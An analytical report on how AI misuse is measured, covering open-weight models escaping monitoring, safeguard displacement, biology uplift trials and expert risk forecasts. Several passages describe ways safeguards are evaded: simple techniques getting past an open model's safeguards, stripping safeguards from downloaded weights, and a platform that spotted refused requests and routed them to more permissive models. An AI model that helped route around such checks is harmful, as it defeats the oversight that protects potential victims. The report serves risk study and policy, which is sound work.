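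In the formula for published cases, the chance of detecting this kind of misuse is zero, so the misuse adds nothing to the total, however common it becomes. The method borrowed from fish counts can't measure it either, because that method estimates only the number of fraudulent accounts on a developer's own service.

Some use of open-weight models can be monitored, because many people use them through hosting companies that have customer accounts and can keep logs. But any number of companies can host the same model, and a customer who loses access through one can switch to another or download the files.

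Published cases are therefore a poor guide to which models criminals prefer. Claude appears in many of them partly because Anthropic looks for misuse of Claude and reports it. An evaluator who chose tests based on these cases would mostly prepare for misuse of closed models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best downloadable models are only months behind closed ones, which makes the blind spot more serious than if they were years behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap by taking an open model's score on a general index of ability and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American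 open model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the best models in existence.

The gap is wider in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus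 4.6, released in February.

These estimates depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or on similar ones, which would make open models seem less far behind than they are.

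AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Misuse reports are also most complete during this period, because anyone who wants the newest abilities has to get them from a company that can monitor their use. The period is short compared with the delay in crime statistics. A fraud committed in January appears in the FBI's figures fifteen months later, and by then people can probably download a model as good as the best one on sale when the fraud happened.

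GLM-5.3's safeguards may do little to stop a criminal. Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks on software without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but others have found similar weaknesses. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of risky hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anyone who has a model's files can also remove its safeguards altogether.

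### Local models in Anthropic's cases

Some private use of local models comes to light, usually because the same person also used a closed model. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that part of the system.

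The platform writes its dossiers with a model that runs on the agency's premises. Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account stopped the design work but didn't affect the finished system. Anthropic's investigators saw how the consultant built the platform, but they can't see how many dossiers it has produced or what happened to the people in them.

A military researcher in China used Claude to write software that ranks radar sites, missile batteries and command posts as targets. The researcher also ran a model on an internal network and connected it to the same software. A small team in Russia designed a swarm of attack drones with an onboard small language model that would choose between attacking, observing and returning. Such a model has to work without a connection to any provider, so no AI company would have a record of its decisions.

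Anthropic learned of these local models only because their owners needed Claude for the engineering. Someone who had done everything with a downloaded model would not be in the report. As open models get better at programming, fewer people will need a closed one, and this source of evidence will shrink.

Anthropic also found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, which accidentally showed Anthropic how those customers were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, believed that Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Moonshot could have seen this request on its own service, but neither company would have known about it if the customer had been running a downloaded copy of Kimi.

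### When safeguards move misuse elsewhere

Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves because police guard one place more closely. The same can happen when a developer improves its safeguards. Suppose 100 scammers use a developer's model, and each cheats 10 people a month. A new classifier drives away 80 of the scammers. Of those, 20 give up and 60 switch to a slightly worse open model, with which each cheats 9 people a month. The developer can truthfully report an 80% fall in scammers on its service, but the number of victims has fallen by only 26%, from 1,000 to 740 a month.

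The number of victims wouldn't have fallen if all 80 had switched to an equally good model, and would have fallen by 80% if the open model had been useless for the purpose. The benefit of a safeguard therefore depends on how much worse open models are than closed ones at the particular task. For a scam letter, the gap hardly matters, because old models write well enough. For laboratory work that only the newest models can help with, a lag of a few months may stop someone completely, but only until an open model catches up.

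Anthropic has evidence that people turn to other models for requests that Claude refuses. One online platform gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military connections, covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developer built a mechanism that identified requests Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if certain forbidden requests reached Claude. Anthropic doesn't identify those models as open-weight or claim that the scientists intended harm.

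To Anthropic, a change like this looks like an improvement because the most worrying requests stop arriving. The company learned where they had gone only because the operator was using Claude to write the software.

In a second case, a researcher working on bird flu used Claude for weeks, but Anthropic's classifiers restricted the work to two of its weaker models. Anthropic estimates that those models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, much less than its best models could have given. Anthropic could still see the researcher's activity because the weaker models were also its own.

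Price is also a reason to switch to open models. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, although that model didn't get as far. Britain's NCSC named cheap open models among the causes of the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. A developer may therefore see fewer misuse cases because criminals have moved to a cheaper model, even if its safeguards haven't improved.

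### Evidence from devices, malware and forums

Even if nobody can watch people use a model, investigators can look at what those users leave behind. Governments, United Nations panels and outside researchers have long studied weapons programmes this way, by examining recovered hardware.

Police who seize a suspect's computer may find a model's files and saved conversations on it. If they examined the computers of 200 people arrested for fraud and found local models in use on 30, the share would be 15%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. If that share doubled the next year while developers' counts of banned scammers fell, a likely explanation would be that scammers had switched to local models. The sample would cover only people who get caught, and a suspect may not have the model at home. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per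 parameter, and running it requires expensive hardware, so many users will rent a server. The company renting out the server has billing records but may not know what its customer is running.

Malware can also contain evidence of AI use. A program that uses a model while it runs needs instructions for that model, and either the address of a service or the model itself. Unmodified copies of a published model are identical, so an analyst can recognise the file by its digital fingerprint. Analysts can find these traces only if the finished program still uses a model. Most of the banned hackers whose accounts Anthropic studied had used Claude to write malicious software, which may not need a model to run.

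Researchers can count how often people on criminal forums recommend particular models. They could check whether mentions of open models rise after a closed model gets stricter safeguards, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. Discussion is only a rough guide to actual use, as with the fraud communities on Dread.

All of these methods require a crime that has already happened, or at least a suspect. They can improve the record for fraud and hacking, but they help much less with a pathogen that nobody has made yet. If a novice were using a downloaded model to plan one, there would be no log of the requests and no outcome to investigate.

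### Counting AI-generated abuse images

People can count some AI harms, such as images of child sexual abuse, without help from the developer whose model produced them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The 40% in the title compares six months with twelve, and the monthly rate rose to about 2.8 times its 2025 level.

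The counts don't show which models made the images. Open models probably produced much of the material, since users can adapt them in private and no provider can block a request. British law forbids people to adapt models to make such images or to share the adapted models, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) explains.

The IWF can count this harm because the image itself is illegal and circulates online, where analysts can find and examine it. A fraudulent letter is harder to count because it usually stays in the victim's inbox.

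The trend still depends on what one counts. The table combines IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) and IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 2024 numbers of images and videos are calculated from the published percentage changes, and those for still images by subtraction.

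| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | about 7,030 | about 4,590 | −35% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

In one year, the number of reports more than doubled while the number of still images fell by about a third. One person posting a large collection can change the image total without much effect on the number of reports. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, creators sometimes make large sets showing the same child, so the figures don't measure the number of victims.

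Better image generators may also make the count less reliable. Analysts identify AI-generated images by obvious mistakes, among other signs, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). As these mistakes become rarer, analysts will misclassify more AI-generated images as photographs, so the count could fall while the amount of material grows.

Reports from the children themselves are closer to a count of victims. InternetUA reported in October that a service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down had received 420 reports of apparently faked or altered pictures so far in 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures are also incomplete, because some children will never discover the pictures or will be too ashamed to report them, but they don't depend on whether AI companies are willing to look for misuse.

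### The case for open models

Closed models are misused too. Nearly every case in Anthropic's report involves criminals or governments getting help from Claude despite its safeguards and monitoring. The evidence can't show that open models cause more harm, because nobody has counted their misuse and the count for closed models is incomplete.

Open models also help people defend themselves. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping. Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and argues that the open world needs "an open shield". But it acknowledges that it can't control what people do with GLM-5.3 once they have the weights. Fasano and colleagues agree that the model's abilities can benefit defenders.

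Most uses of downloadable models have nothing to do with attack or defence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves on their phones without a signal. The privacy that hides a criminal's requests also lets a hospital or law firm use a model without sending confidential records to another company.

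Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* also concludes that restricting the best closed models has become largely pointless. That conclusion is too strong if the restriction gives defenders a head start of several months. By Fasano and colleagues' count, Mythos Preview's first users found more than 10,000 flaws in important software during that time. But a head start helps only if somebody repairs the flaws, and by late May maintainers had fixed few of those reported to them.

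Researchers outside the company can also test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one. They can examine how it works internally, and its developer can't alter or withdraw the copy they are studying. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how Epoch used GLM-5.3 to show that a model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Evaluators can therefore learn a lot about what an open model could do, while knowing very little about how people are using it.

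## How uplift studies estimate harms that have not happened

An uplift study can provide evidence about whether AI would help a novice make a pathogen before any novice has tried. It compares how people with and without AI perform on a safe stand-in for the task. Investigators looking for traces of such a pathogen can't find any until a novice has tried to make one.

The results so far depend heavily on the task. AI has helped novices a great deal with written plans and biology questions, but in the largest published laboratory trial it made no clear difference to whether they completed the work.

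### How an uplift study works

Researchers first decide whose misuse worries them. They usually recruit novices when studying misuse of known pathogens and experts when studying new weapons. They then randomly choose who can use AI, so that the groups differ in talent and motivation only by chance. Otherwise, the most motivated people might all choose AI, and the results of their effort would look like a benefit of the model.

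The task has to be harmless but require skills similar to those needed to cause the harm. Volunteers may produce a harmless virus in a laboratory, or write a plan that nobody will carry out. The graders shouldn't know which volunteers had access to AI, because a grader who expects AI to help may mark those volunteers' answers more generously.

If 10 of 50 people succeed with AI and 5 of 50 succeed without it, the uplift ratio is 2, but a few lucky people could have produced that result. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true ratio in 95% of repeated studies. Here the interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.4, so AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or raised it to about five times as high. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.7.

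A task can also be too easy to reveal a difference. If 80% of people succeed without AI, even a perfect assistant can't raise the ratio of success rates with and without AI above 1.25. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, so it had little room to help. When a task is too hard, nearly everyone in both groups fails, and the few successes are largely luck.

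The ratio also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with ordinary websites, 8% with a free downloadable model and 10% with a new model. The new model doubles the success rate compared with websites, but raises it by only a quarter compared with the free model. Both figures are correct, so a developer can make the new model look alarming or harmless by publishing only one of them.

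### Plans on paper

OpenAI and RAND, an American research institute, each published an early uplift study in January 2024. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students tasks that involved planning a biological threat. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, differences that chance could explain. RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, write attack plans. One model slightly lowered their scores and another slightly raised them. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the study partly tested the safeguards. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much.

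In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on the main steps involved. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, so the scores with Claude were 1.70 and 2.53 times the internet-only score.

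Anthropic estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but so close that Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. That caution was reasonable with such small groups. Anthropic reports both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If those are margins of error, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or higher than 6 (76% against 12%), although neither extreme is likely.

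The upper limit could not be reached because of a ceiling effect. Nobody can score more than 100%, so with the comparison group averaging 25%, the highest possible ratio was 4. Anthropic also gave a limit of 0.8 in "raw uplift". If that means the difference between the two groups' average scores, it could not be reached either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

These scores are averages, so they also don't show how many people succeeded. Every participant made critical errors. If success means a plan without any, both groups had a success rate of zero and the ratio between them is undefined.

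Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) still used the Opus 4 result as evidence about Opus 4.6 because the company hadn't repeated the trial. It was reserving these expensive trials for weaker models when it was unclear which safeguards they required. To evaluate Mythos Preview later that year, it gave similar planning tasks to 33 biologists with doctorates. They averaged 0.37 out of 1 without AI and 0.64 with it, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

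Such trials are uncommon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, listed one only for Anthropic.

### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the physical work of biology, without which a good plan is of little use. The research group Active Site, which ran the study, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. It paid them to work in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

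Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being randomly assigned to a group. Afterwards, 77 people could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the rest of the internet. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results for this group, but four people still reported using AI occasionally.

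The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The instructions stated only the goals, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The samples carried code names, and staff assessed those from both groups together without knowing who had used AI.

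Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the group with AI would have had the higher rate. The result is evidence against a very large benefit, but it is consistent with AI doubling the completion rate, leaving it unchanged or lowering it.

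The trial was too small because the work proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

People with AI did better on less demanding measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of people without it. If AI made no difference, a lead that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. People with AI completed this task about six days earlier. Of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of people with AI than without it.

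Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance, but it uses far more of the data than an analysis based only on the nine people who finished everything.

An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), tested whether AI helped people more than internet access alone. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory had to make bacteria produce a particular molecule. With only ten participants, the study was also too small to show a clear difference.

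### Why question sets and laboratory work give different results

AI looks much more helpful on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks about problems that arise in virology experiments. In an account published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the Active Site trial reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. The novices in the trial could use o3, but this did not make them as capable as virologists.

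Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that need no laboratory. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They beat experts on three of the four sets for which there were expert scores. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, objects that the ratio hides low accuracy, about 5% without AI and 17% with it. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published one presumably comes from a statistical model.)

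The table compares these scores with the Opus 4 planning trial and two results from the Active Site trial.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology question sets | about 5% | about 17% | 4.16 |
| Written acquisition plan | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The ratio falls as the task gets closer to a whole laboratory project. The studies used different people, models and scoring, so the exact sizes of the gaps mean little, but there are good reasons to expect the pattern.

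An expert who writes a test question usually supplies the relevant facts in the right technical terms, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice what is relevant, ask about it and recognise a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were getting less from the models than they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped a model diagnose the problem.

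Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. The original analysis of the DNA assembly task counted 56 people who requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as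 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

The 41% may overstate what the others could have done, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, many people went wrong at a step that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could find more uplift. A model's next release can correct its bad advice, even if novices' clumsiness may remain a barrier for years.

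In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who also work at SecureBio, argue that society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection at all. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people normally gain through practice. They say the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells. But very few completed all three core tasks, and a weak barrier at each step can still stop most people from finishing a long project.

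Britain's AISI found a larger benefit in a narrower task. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those using the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This doesn't contradict the Active Site result, because writing a feasible procedure is only part of the work. AISI also warned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

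Tests on a computer can also make a model look less capable than it is. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot. After researchers showed the model the error messages and it corrected its code, the robot assembled the DNA in all three attempts. The model had done less well in simulation, possibly because it didn't always check its own work there.

If robots do more of the lab work, a novice's lack of practice will matter less, and trials of people working in a lab will miss part of the danger. Some newer tests don't involve people. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of AI agents working alone. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory project OpenAI's newest Astra model can complete by itself. These tests can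 reveal new abilities quickly, but they don't show what a particular person would achieve with the model.

### What a ratio leaves out

If AI doubles novices' success, the annual chance of an attack rises from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, or from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, depending on what the chance was without AI.

Laboratory success is only one factor in the baseline. A simple formula shows the others:

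attacks a year = people who try × share who persist × chance of getting materials × chance of making the pathogen × chance of an effective release × chance that it spreads

Suppose 40 people a year try to carry out an attack with a pathogen, and half persist. Of those who persist, 10% get the materials, and 5% of that group make the pathogen. A release works 10% of the time, and the pathogen then spreads 10% of the time. The result is one attack per 1,000 years. If 400 people try, the rate is one per 100 years. If only four try, and 1% of those who persist get the materials, the rate is one per 100,000 years. The laboratory step has the same 5% success rate in all three cases.

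The Active Site trial measured something close to that step and little else. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and materials, so participants didn't have to buy anything without arousing suspicion, and they didn't release anything. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the programme, so their excellent attendance doesn't show how long someone working alone and in secret would persist. Intent can't be part of the experiment. Anthropic has caught a few users doing risky biology, but those cases don't show how many people want to cause a pandemic.

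AI could also affect the steps that the trial left out. If a model makes someone 20% more likely to pass each of five obstacles, they become about 2.5 times as likely to pass all five. A trial of one step would show only the 20% increase. Conversely, if nobody can get the materials, even a large improvement in laboratory skill adds no attacks.

A larger trial would do little to narrow the final estimate, because most of the uncertainty comes from the baseline. The 95% range for a typical task in the Active Site trial runs from 0.74 to 2.62, a factor of about 3.5, while the baselines in the example differ by a factor of 1,000. Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't sure how uplift in a test translates into the real world, and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. Such models need experts to supply probabilities for the missing steps.

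Hacking may offer a way to check whether uplift studies predict real harm. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by AISI, in which 157 people attempted hacking exercises with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. If the results of such trials predicted later changes in recorded attacks well, researchers would have more reason to trust similar trials for pathogens. But the hacking records have their own attribution problem, and the findings may not carry over to pathogens because hackers don't need a laboratory.

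### Objections to the trials

Critics can reasonably call the Active Site trial underpowered, meaning too small to detect effects that would matter. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result still gives some confidence that there was no large effect. That is fair for the models and novices tested, but it is weak assurance about a pandemic, because even a modest increase could matter if the baseline is high. It would be a mistake to report the trial as proof that AI doesn't help.

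It is less clear whether the tasks were too easy or too hard. Hong and colleagues split the project into separate tasks and simplified some of them, especially the DNA assembly. A real attacker would also have to set up a laboratory. But participants couldn't study the subject at home, ask another person for help or continue beyond eight weeks, all of which a determined attacker could do. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the world.

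Another reason for caution is that the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial, and a finding that AI gives little help suits its members. But the funders had no authority over the design, and Hong and colleagues registered their main comparison in advance and assessed the samples blind. These precautions make the result hard to influence, although they don't prevent an unsuitable choice of task.

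The most serious practical objection is that trials are slow. Four leading models came out during this one, and the models it tested were already out of date when Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended.

METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check the quick tests that developers run on every model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another well-known set of biology questions. Staff time is a tighter constraint than money, since the trial occupied a team of four for more than a year. But once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model is fairly easy. The trial also gives later researchers a measured success rate for novices without AI, a figure experts had disputed. According to METR,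 several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk because of the results.

The proposal works only for models that developers host, because developers can't strengthen the safeguards on a downloadable model after release. Even for hosted models, safeguards can take months to build, so METR advises developers to build them before a trial shows that they are needed.

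## Expert judgement where there are no data

Laboratory trials do not measure everything needed to estimate the risk, such as how many people want to start a pandemic and how many of them could get the materials. Analysts often fill these gaps with expert elicitation, which follows a fixed procedure so that the result depends less on who speaks most confidently.

### How elicitation works

In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds. Each expert gives an answer with reasons, reads what the others wrote, and may then change their answer. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the rounds clear up disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions and leave the genuine ones.

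The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds discussion among the experts. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess. For most quantities, the expert also estimates how likely the true value is to lie between the two limits. The experts then see one another's estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and privately estimate again. The discussion is meant to share evidence and expose different readings of the question, so the experts don't have to agree. An analyst combines the second set of estimates mathematically.

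Neither procedure requires a check on whether the experts are good at estimating. Cooke's method, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, includes this check by having experts answer "seed" questions from their own field as well as the questions the study needs answered. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of foodborne disease that used the method, the ideal seed question is one whose answer is not yet known but will be later.

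Suppose two experts each give 90% ranges for 20 seed questions. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the true answers. The first expert's ranges contain 17, and a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about a third of the time. The second expert's ranges contain only 12, which a well-calibrated expert would do about once in 2,400 tries, so the second expert's answers to the real questions would get little or no weight. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains that experts can't earn more weight just by giving very wide ranges, because the method also scores how informative their answers are.

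### Averaging two very small probabilities

The choice of average can matter as much as the choice of experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. Take one person at each of these points and pool their answers in two ways:

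arithmetic mean = (0.005% + 1%) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.50%

geometric mean = √(0.005% × 1%) ≈ 0.07%

The first is one outbreak every 200 years and the second is one every 1,400 years, from the same two answers.

The more worried expert's estimate largely determines the arithmetic mean. If the sceptic's estimate falls a hundredfold, to 0.00005%, the arithmetic mean is still 0.50%, but the geometric mean drops to 0.007%. If the sceptic's estimate is zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other expert's estimate is.

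The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean depends on why the two experts disagree. If one of them is right about the danger and we can't tell which, there is an even chance that the probability is 1%, and the arithmetic mean is right. If both are making rough guesses from the same evidence, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is the better estimate. For unprecedented events, we often can't tell which case applies.

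Many surveys report the median, which in a large panel is often closer to the geometric mean than to the arithmetic mean. If five experts say 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median and the geometric mean are both 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean is 2.2%.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), was the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons when it appeared. They surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%.

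The participants then considered thirteen capabilities that AI might gain. The specialists' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. By the formula for added harm, this fivefold increase means that such AI would add 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

Williams and colleagues also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if the leading models were closed and protected against attempts to get round their refusals, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The specialists expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the best open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, so the 0.4% estimate applies only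 if models are controlled more tightly than they are now.

Most of the panel forecast that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but tests with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Taken literally, the specialists' answers meant that their forecast for 2028 should then have been 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters, months after the o3 result, the median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of event. The panels were different, and some forecasters may not have known about the result. People may also change their minds less after an event than they had predicted they would. If so, answers to "what if" questions about AI are a poor guide to what the same experts will believe later.

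The 0.3% in the later survey also covers accidental leaks from laboratories. An uplift ratio for novices requires the baseline for deliberate attacks by novices, which must be lower.

### Forecasts of wider AI catastrophes

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put broader questions to its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fewer expected it to come from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

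Experts' estimates for a far larger disaster, in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, depended on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median probabilities were 1% and 10%.

The panel also forecast an amplified harm, the cybercrime losses that people report to the FBI. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, compared with about $21 billion in 2025. These two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5, while those for the largest disaster by 2030 differ by a factor of more than 12. Because criminals use AI in both scenarios, the gap between the cybercrime forecasts does not measure everything AI adds to the losses.

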